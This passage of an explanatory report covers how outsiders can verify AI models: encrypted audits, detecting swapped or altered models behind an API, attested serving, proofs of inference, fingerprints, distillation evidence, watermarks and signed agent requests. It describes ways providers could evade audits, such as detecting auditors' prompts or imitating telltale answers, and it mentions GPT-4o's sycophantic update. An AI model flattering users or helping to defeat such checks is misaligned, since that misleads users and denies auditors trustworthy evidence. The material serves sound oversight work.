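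*Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, writing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than seven months. Multiple-choice tests are more realistic. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100, so 1,000 questions of that length would take about four days. This system hides the question but is not designed to protect the weights.

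Most of these systems also assume that both sides follow the protocol. A developer could run a better-behaved model on the encrypted questions instead of the one being audited, and the auditor would need a separate proof to detect the swap.

### What a result gives away

A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about ten bits of information. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples contain 6.4 trillion bits. A dishonest test program would need more than 600 billion runs to leak all the weights through its scores. If it could return a one-megabyte report each time, 800,000 runs would be enough.

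A limit on output size therefore protects the weights very well, but it can still let through short pieces of private data, such as a user's ten-digit phone number. The limit also gives the auditor less detail. AVERI's staff decrypted and read Gemini's answers to judge them, which they could not have done if only a score had left the enclave.

Results that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an auditor asks how many of a chatbot's users mentioned a certain illness, then asks the same question with one named person left out. If the totals are 4,012 and 4,011, she has learned that this person mentioned it. A series of scores can similarly reveal something about a secret test. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best. The remedy mentioned earlier, using new questions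 for every run, takes the auditor time because good questions are slow to write.

Reviewers can catch some of these tricks by comparing each query with earlier ones. But they then learn what the auditor is looking for, and a developer that does its own reviewing could reject awkward queries. Software can do part of the reviewing. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a monitor checks each answer before it leaves the enclave and has it reworded if it reveals too much. One model took 1.9 seconds to answer, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and rewording added another 29.4. With the monitor, 1,000 answers would take almost three hours instead of about half an hour, even if none needed rewording.

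Differential privacy counters the subtraction trick by adding a random number to each total, large enough to hide any one person's effect on it. With a typical error of 14, the totals 4,012 and 4,011 might come out as 4,003 and 4,020, which reveals almost nothing about the person left out. This noise barely affects a total of 10,000, but it makes a total of 12 useless. The noise must also be larger if the auditor is allowed to ask many questions, because she could otherwise ask the same one 100 times and average the noise away.

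### Datasets and user conversations

The same arrangements work for data. A child-safety organisation could load its secret list of image hashes into an enclave alongside a developer's training dataset. The organisation would learn how many files matched, and the developer would learn which files to delete.

User conversations are harder to protect, because removing names often doesn't hide who the users are. In 2006 AOL published 20 million web searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. In late 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

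OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners set up in 2020, lets health researchers analyse the family-doctor records of most people in England without seeing the records. A researcher writes her program using invented patients. The platform then runs it in the data centres that already hold the records. Before releasing the resulting tables, trained staff check them, remove very small counts and round the rest. The platform also publishes a log of the programs it runs. One early study covered 17 million adults.

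A regulator could send a classifier to a chatbot's logs in the same way, to count how often the chatbot helped with cyberattacks. However, an AI developer could leave embarrassing conversations out of the logs, whereas the companies that store England's medical records have little stake in what researchers find. If seven people got real help with a biological weapon, the rule that removes small counts would also hide the most important finding in the data.

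AI companies already publish summaries of this kind. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model writes a short description of each conversation without private details, and software groups similar descriptions. The system drops groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use in which software classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them.

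Outsiders can't check much of this. The company picks the conversations, writes the model's instructions and decides which findings to publish. An auditor could plant several hundred conversations on an unusual topic and see whether the summary reports them in the right proportion. That would test the software, but a company that wanted to hide something would have no reason to hide the planted topic. Running the summary program in an enclave would prove which program produced the summary, but not that the logs were complete. To find rare, serious cases, an evaluator still needs to read some of the original conversations, under strict rules on what they may take away.

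## Is the model in service the one that was audited?

Even a secure audit covers only one version of a model at one time. The developer may then release a different version or change the service later, and users will usually see the same name. By comparing answers, an outsider can often tell when the whole model has been replaced. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can tie an answer to a particular file of weights. Since November 2026, cryptographic proofs have worked for a model with 400 billion parameters. But a product's behaviour also depends on instructions, filters and tools, which these checks often leave out. Showing where a model came from is even harder, especially if its developer trained it on another model's answers.

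### How a service changes under the same name

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name never changed, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out. A service can also change in other ways:

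- A host can compress the model by rounding its weights. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up 800 gigabytes with 16-bit weights but only 200 with 4-bit ones, so it needs far fewer chips.
- Someone can edit the standing instructions or the filters. Altered instructions caused three incidents with xAI's Grok in 2025.
- The provider can route some requests to a cheaper model, or to a faulty server by mistake. Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.
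- A customer can fine-tune the model, which may remove safeguards in the weights. Controls outside the model, such as account limits, can survive this, as Ansari notes.

The Grok and Claude cases come from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

Version labels don't reliably show whether the model in service is the one that was audited. OpenAI used to return a code with each answer that was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common made up only 18.8% of the total. An auditor therefore could not have used the code to confirm that the weights stayed the same. The weights may not have changed, since a new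 code may mean only that a different server answered.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor with a reference copy of the model can send the same prompts to the copy and the service and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. She can't rely on identical answers, because a model's output is partly random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even with the randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly matched the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts.

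Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how often answers agree. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference copy answers red, red and blue, and the service answers blue, blue and green. Within each set, one pair out of three agrees. Between the sets, two pairs out of nine agree. The score is the sum of the two within-set rates minus twice the between-set rate, or 1/3 + 1/3 − 2 × 2/9 ≈ 0.22. If both sets came from the same model, the score would average zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

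Three answers from each side are too few to prove anything, so the tester needs to know how often such a score would occur by chance. She can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a score as high as the real comparison did, she concludes that the models differ.

The test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would be expected to flag only one or two by chance. Some services were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each test cost less than a dollar, but it couldn't show whether a difference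 came from compression, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

Later work found limits to this approach. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from the original model and a compressed version, and the test did no better than chance when only 20% came from the compressed one. Honest hosts also use different settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by looking for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. A different setting tends to shift all the answers a little, while occasional substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few outliers. In its experiments, this method detected low rates of substitution with few queries.

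Outright fraud is easier to spot. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small free model.

### Watching for changes

Closed models have no public reference copy. An auditor can still record a model's answers during the audit and compare later answers with them, but repeating a large test every day would be expensive.

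Chauvin and colleagues made this about 30 times cheaper by choosing prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness turned down, repeating a prompt nearly always produces the same first token. For these prompts the first token varies, and a tiny change to the weights can make the model consistently choose one of the two. To find them, the tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. The tester then sends these repeatedly, records the mix of answers, and checks later whether it has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for most of the 131 services they tried.

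*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring a service that reveals token probabilities at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The paper's hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. However, many providers don't reveal these probabilities.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that a change detector can't show which model was running when monitoring began. The auditor therefore has to take the first measurements on the system she audited, not on the public service after release.

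These tests are much weaker against a provider that expects them. It could recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the audited model. *What the Middleman Delivers* also cites a method for fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate the telltale answers of a stronger one. The auditor can make evasion harder by using ordinary-looking accounts and new prompts, and could also demand the random numbers that the service used to pick each token. Anyone with the weights could then recompute almost exactly what the service should have written. *DiFR* explains that this leaves a cheater much less room to deviate than a comparison of distributions does.

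### Attaching a certificate to each answer

Attested serving moves the check inside the data centre. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, where a program signs every answer, as the test program signed its score in the earlier example. The certificate gives the hashes of the weights and anything else the program loaded, such as the standing instructions. A user's software compares these hashes with the ones in the audit report.

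Serving a model this way slows it modestly. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a small Llama model on one H100 produced 15% fewer tokens per second with a single user and 3% fewer with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use.

The same hardware can also prevent an unapproved system from starting. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs outlined in 2025. A security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called the scheme an early sketch. According to noze, companies today can show an auditor only a log, and logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service.

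An owner who physically attacks the server may be able to forge the certificates. The owner could cheat more simply by running a second, unattested service next to the first. Certificates therefore help only if users' software rejects answers without them, or if a regulator regularly buys answers anonymously and checks them for certificates.

### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted hardware. The provider commits to the weights, answers the question, and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to this answer. Until recently this was practical only for small models. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers from the company and several universities introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick. With 400 billion parameters, it is the largest model for which anyone has proved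 inference. Another system followed the same month, described by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. It handles smaller models but longer texts:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time per token, on one chip | 9 milliseconds | 23 milliseconds |
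| Computation, compared with inference | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are relative to different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which system is more efficient. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

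FlashProve reaches its speed of nine milliseconds by processing 24 texts together, which takes about 220 seconds. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows its text, which works out to about nine seconds per confirmed token. A provider can instead prove a whole stored reply, but under a looser criterion that doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of words or detect whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point.

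Like existing proofs of training, both systems use a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. A provider that wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version, so the auditor should test that version.

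As of December 2026, nobody has refuted the cryptographic assumptions behind either system. Both rely on hash functions, BLAKE2b in FlashProve and BLAKE3 in Sable, and nobody has published a practical attack on either function. Some earlier systems of this kind also relied on an optimistic conjecture about error-correcting codes. Mathematicians disproved its strongest form in late 2025, but Sable uses only proven bounds. Neither system assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026.

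Software bugs are a more immediate worry. The FlashProve team verified the protocol with the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match.

A regulator could avoid most of the extra computation by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The provider would first commit to all its answers, and the regulator would then pick some at random. As with reruns of training segments, 300 random checks would very probably expose a provider that used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. Even if each proof takes 94 times the computation normally needed for an answer, proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the provider's total computation.

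In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the service runs normally, with its usual floating-point arithmetic, and the provider later proves randomly chosen pieces of each answer's computation to within a rounding tolerance. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Proving one response took 450 seconds even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

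### A system is more than its weights

If a provider removes the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the product becomes more dangerous than the one the auditor tested. A proof about the model's weights remains valid, though, because the weights have not changed.

The gap is wider for agents, which act on the results of searches and other tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover only the model's computation, so a provider could invent a search result and still prove that the right model responded to it. A useful certificate would have to list the instructions, filters, tools and routing rules as well as the weights. Song's design commits to hidden instructions but doesn't guarantee that what outside tools return is true. Attestation can cover more of the system with less computation if the filters and tools also run on attested machines.

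### When does a change need a new audit?

Providers change their services too often for an auditor to repeat the whole audit after every change. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's frontier AI law requires developers to disclose and justify a "substantial modification", but somebody still has to decide which changes count as substantial.

The size of a statistical difference between two models' outputs is a poor guide to how much the change matters for safety. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning that consisted of a single pass over 1,000 harmless examples. Moving a model to different chips can also change its wording. But a one-line edit to a model's instructions may barely affect its ordinary answers while making it much more willing to help an attacker.

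It makes more sense to record every change and choose which tests to repeat based on the type of change. After a move to new chips, a brief comparison of the model's answers might be enough. After compression or a change of filter, the auditor could rerun the tests of how the model responds to dangerous requests. If the model gets a new tool, the auditor would need to test what it can do with that tool. Further training can affect any of the model's behavior, so it should be followed by the widest set of tests.

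The repeated tests must include enough requests to detect a difference that matters. Suppose the audited system helped with 1% of dangerous requests and the updated one helps with 3%. With 200 requests to each, the auditor would expect two harmful answers from the first and six from the second, a difference that could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests to each, the auditor would expect about 10 and 30, a difference of more than three standard errors.

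She should also compare each new version with the audited one rather than the previous one. If each update added 0.2 percentage points to the rate, no single increase would look serious, but ten updates would triple it.

### Where did the model come from?

A company may present a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model as its own. This matters for licences, and also for safety, because the copy may have inherited a known flaw.

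If both sets of weights are available, comparing them directly can be a very strong test. The correlation between two unrelated lists of ten million random numbers is typically about 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003. Light fine-tuning changes weights so little that their correlation with the originals often stays above 0.99, which is far too high to be chance.

Someone who copies a model can hide the copying by reordering its neurons, the model's basic computing units. If all their connections move with them, the model's answers stay the same, but a direct comparison of the weights fails. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets around this. For each neuron in one model, the tester finds the most similar neuron in the other, first using one group of weights and then using another. The two searches tend to pick the same neuron if the models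 are related, but would agree only about once in 10,000 tries if the models are unrelated and have 10,000 neurons in a layer.

Without the suspect model's weights, the tester has to rely on its behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But similar answers don't prove that one model was derived from another. Gao and colleagues found that models from one family write more alike than models of the same size, and unrelated developers may also train on much of the same data.

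Unusual knowledge shared by two models is better evidence that they are related. In 2024, a team that included Stanford students withdrew its model Llama3-V after people noticed that it resembled one from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips and made the same mistakes, although the Chinese model's developers had scanned and labelled the strips themselves and never published the data.

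A developer can create such evidence by planting a fingerprint, for example by training its model to answer a secret random phrase with another random phrase. An unrelated model would almost never give the right reply. The developer has to plant the fingerprint before release, and someone who copies the model may remove it through further training.

### What could show that a company distilled a rival's model?

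On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A distilled model may share none of the original's weights, so a weight comparison would find two unrelated models even if every training example came from the American one. The accusation combines several claims that need different evidence:

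| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company collected the answers | The American provider's logs, payment records and network addresses | The accounts may belong to a reseller |
| It trained on them | A watermark or planted phrase that its model has learned | The text may have reached it through the public web |
| They explain its model's abilities | Training the model again without them | Only the company has the data to do this |

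Logs can reveal large-scale collection of a model's outputs. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This would be strong evidence if an independent examiner confirmed the link between the accounts and the companies, but outsiders can't confirm it from Anthropic's summary.

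An American provider could show that a company trained on its answers by planting a canary, the kind of random string described earlier, only in its answers to suspicious accounts. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so the provider could later test their models for the string, but a developer that filtered or reworded the answers might have removed it. A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is much weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text by and about both.

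No such test can measure how much distillation helped. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To settle this, someone would have to train comparable models with and without the American models' answers, using the Chinese companies' own data.

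In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly replied that distillation is a standard technique. Reuters notes that it is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. The officials defended the practice without denying that it took place, so better detection would not resolve this part of the dispute. Governments would first have to agree on which kinds of distillation to forbid.

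## Can output and actions be traced to the AI system behind them?

The checks in the previous section apply to a service that openly runs an AI model. But a teacher with an essay, an editor with a photograph or a website owner with a strange visitor may not know whether AI was involved. Developers can help by hiding watermarks in what their models produce, attaching signed records to files and having AI agents sign their requests. Such a mark is usually good evidence that a particular company's system was involved, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, because marks get lost and many systems never add them.

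### Counting green words

In the simplest text watermark, the developer applies the green and red lists described earlier for training data to the model's answers. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding text determine a new split of the vocabulary before each token, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens.

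The detector turns the count into a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the green list's share of the vocabulary. In unmarked text, about γT tokens would be green by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of that count. If γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green, the count is 30 above the expected 100, and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100,000 times.

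*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the false-positive rate can be higher in practice than the formula implies. A provider should therefore also measure it on human-written text.

Watermark detection is much less reliable on short texts. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 35 would score at least that high.

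The other problem is that a watermark has little effect on predictable text. Suppose the watermark multiplies the odds of green tokens against red ones by five. If the model gives "grey" and "overcast" equal chances and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 83%. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which the model might give "Mathematica" a 99.9% chance. If "Mathematica" is red, the chance of any green word rises only from 0.1% to 0.5%.

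A text with 65% green tokens reaches a z-score of 4 after about 180 tokens. If the model had no choice about half of the tokens, the green share would fall to 57.5%, and the detector would need about 710 tokens. Computer code and short factual answers contain many such tokens.

### How SynthID marks text

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. Its text version, published in 2024 in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, chooses each token through a small tournament. In the simplest form, the software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. The watermark's key and the preceding few tokens determine whether each token in the vocabulary gets a 0 or a 1, and a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0.

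The winner has a 1 three times out of four if the two candidates are different tokens, but only half the time if they are the same token. The detector averages these numbers over the text and checks whether the result is above one half. In the version that providers report using, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, so a single answer should be no worse than an unmarked one.

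Google compared user feedback on about 20 million live answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference between marked and unmarked ones. Outsiders can't repeat that test, because they can't switch the watermark off. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, instead ran the open-source version of SynthID on two openly available models. They set the detector to a false-positive rate of 1%:

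| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC, prose at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC, code at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Code passing its tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code passing its tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark affected prose no more than a change of random seed did. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users complained that it would ruin Claude's code. The results in the table lend some support to that complaint for one model and none for the other. Regulators should worry more about detecting the watermark in code, which was barely better than guessing. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector and default settings, so a commercial system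 may do better, but no provider has published figures to show it.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because the number assigned to a token depends on the tokens before it, typically four. Changing one token therefore also spoils the evidence at the next four positions. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate that if an editor replaces each token with probability d, the signal shrinks to (1 − d)^5 of its original strength, so replacing one token in ten leaves 59%. Because the detector can't identify which positions survived, it then needs almost three times as much text to reach the same confidence.

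### Can outsiders check for a text watermark?

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all current Claude models and several older ones. Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some business customers, so a teacher acting alone would probably not get access.

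*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes an attempt by an outsider without the key to find out whether Claude carried a watermark. The method has the model write a phrase and a long number, then choose one of four fruits. If there is a watermark, the tokens just before the fruit determine which fruit the key favours, so changing the number's last digit should shift the choice in a consistent direction.

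An established test of this kind found no sign of a watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned test, the share of one fruit shifted by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the pattern of refusals broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points.

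By November, Anthropic also listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked. On identical prompts, the shift for Sonnet 5 had grown from 12 to 47 points, which is good evidence of a watermark. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift, despite being listed as watermarked. A regulator therefore couldn't use an outside test that finds no watermark to accuse a provider of leaving it out. The regulator would need the provider's detector and settings.

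### Why images and audio hold more

A watermark can use at most 200 token choices in a 200-token answer, compared with a million brightness values in a million-pixel photograph. Nobody notices if one of those values changes by a single step out of 256.

Suppose a key randomly marks half the pixels in a million-pixel image "up" and half "down", and the software shifts each pixel's brightness by one step in that direction. The detector subtracts the total brightness of the "down" pixels from that of the "up" pixels. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50 steps, the result for an unmarked photograph varies around zero with a standard deviation of 50,000. The watermark adds a million, which is 20 standard deviations. A quarter of the image would still give a result of 10 standard deviations if the detector knew which quarter it was. Audio also has many values to adjust, since ten seconds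 at CD quality contain 441,000 measurements per channel.

SynthID's image version uses an encoder to add a watermark to a finished picture and a matching decoder to look for it, so it works with any image generator, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Google says SynthID has marked more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

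On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to everyone. According to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*), it recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a regulator could not use the public site to survey a whole social network.

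### Signed records attached to files

A watermark usually carries little information beyond its own presence. Provenance metadata can record much more. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and works roughly like this for an AI-generated image:

1. The image generator writes a record stating that AI made the image and which program did it. It adds a hash of the image and signs the record with its company's secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
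2. A user crops the image in an editing program that supports the standard. The program writes a second record that describes the edit and includes the first record. It then hashes the cropped image and signs with its own maker's key.
3. A viewer's software checks the signatures and recomputes the hash. If someone has changed the image since the last signature, the hash won't match.

The signer is normally the company that makes the software or camera, so the record doesn't have to name the user. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but the record may still be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a flaw let the camera sign an image it had not taken.

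The record is also easy to lose. Many platforms drop the metadata when they compress uploaded images, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Google and OpenAI therefore use watermarks as well. A watermark that survives can hold a number pointing to an online copy of the lost record.

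### Detectors that look for AI style

Other detectors need no help from the developer, so they can flag text from a model that adds no marks. They look for wording typical of AI or measure how predictable a text is to a language model. However, their false-positive rate depends on whose writing they examine.

Early detectors of AI-generated text did badly. In 2023, OpenAI's detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, probably because text with a smaller vocabulary is more predictable.

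The best commercial detectors of AI-written text have improved a lot. Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, tested several detectors in 2025 on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing. Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean 50 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays, and new models and new kinds of writing can raise the rate without anyone noticing. A high score is therefore a reason to ask a student about an essay, but weak grounds for failing it.

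### Removed, forged and missing marks

Watermarks can be removed or forged. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof that someone with suitable tools for judging and altering text can remove any watermark without lowering the text's quality. The proof makes strong assumptions, and casual users may never try to remove a watermark, but a regulator using watermarks should expect to catch careless people more often than determined ones. People may also forge a watermark to make genuine material look artificial or to blame a particular company.

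Anyone who downloads a model's weights can usually run it without the software that adds the watermark. Researchers have built watermarks into the weights themselves, but further training may weaken these watermarks. So when a detector finds no watermark, the output could be a person's work, the work of an unmarked model, or marked output that someone has edited heavily.

A positive result also does not prove that the ideas in a document came from an AI system. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate her own draft could end up with a watermarked document. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for a detector to find the watermark. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

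Some users fear that the watermark identifies them. Anthropic says it contains nothing about a user, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues agree that the published method stores no such information, but note that a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key detects its watermark. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without auditing its keys.

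### What three governments require

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Who must add hidden marks | Providers of generative systems | Providers with over a million monthly users | Online services that generate content |
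| Hidden mark | Machine-readable; the law leaves the method open | Provider, system version, time and a unique identifier | Metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Providers must offer it as an option | Required where content could mislead the public |
| Duties on platforms | None in the AI Act's marking rules | From 1 January 2027, show provenance data and don't knowingly remove it | Check metadata and label AI content |

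China's rules depend most on platforms. A platform must label content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds signs of AI. These labels allow for some doubt, and platforms can still label content that has lost its metadata.

The EU's law gives little technical detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code from June 2026, supplies more. Companies that sign it agree to mark most media with both signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text, where metadata would not survive copying, they must watermark anything longer than 200 tokens. According to the law firm PLMJ, keeping a log of outputs doesn't satisfy the code by itself.

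Under the 200-token rule, marking begins at that length, but the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed most marked prose of 200 tokens, even when it was unedited. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want detectors to report "inconclusive" when the evidence falls between two limits. One limit protects people from false accusations, and the other helps avoid clearing marked text by mistake.

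Signatories to the code must also offer a free way to detect their marks, although they may restrict access to text detectors while these remain unreliable. A fact-checker with an unfamiliar image may have to try several companies' tools. According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a shared method of sending each query to the right detector.

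The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, are not on the list. They can comply in other ways, but would have to show the authorities that their measures are adequate.

### How many companies comply?

The best figures on marking AI-generated images are from before the EU and Californian rules applied. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. Many of the smaller products ran on another company's model, so a few model developers could considerably raise the share with adequate machine-readable marking by building it into their models.

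In 2025, the publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to large social networks. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them, although several of the companies had publicly promised to label such content.

An inspector can easily repeat both tests by generating images, reading their metadata and uploading them, but text is harder to test. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider has good reason to switch the watermark off where few alternative words would fit, as in code, and that no provider has disclosed how much of its output goes unmarked as a result. A regulator would need to generate text through ordinary accounts, run it through the provider's detector and ask for the raw scores, since a "yes" or "no" doesn't show how close each text came to the cut-off.

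### Signing an agent's requests

An agent that books a flight or changes a file on a server may not write enough text to hold a watermark. The website it visits receives requests from a network address, which many customers of a cloud company may share. Programs usually include a name in their requests, but anyone can use any name.

Digital signatures are harder to fake. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website. The agent's software uses the matching secret key to sign the name of the site it is contacting and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature. Someone who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after it expires.

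OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, checks such signatures. Visa's protocol for shopping agents uses the same method. But the *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 agents, found that only the ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Some of the others sent requests that looked as if they came from an ordinary browser.

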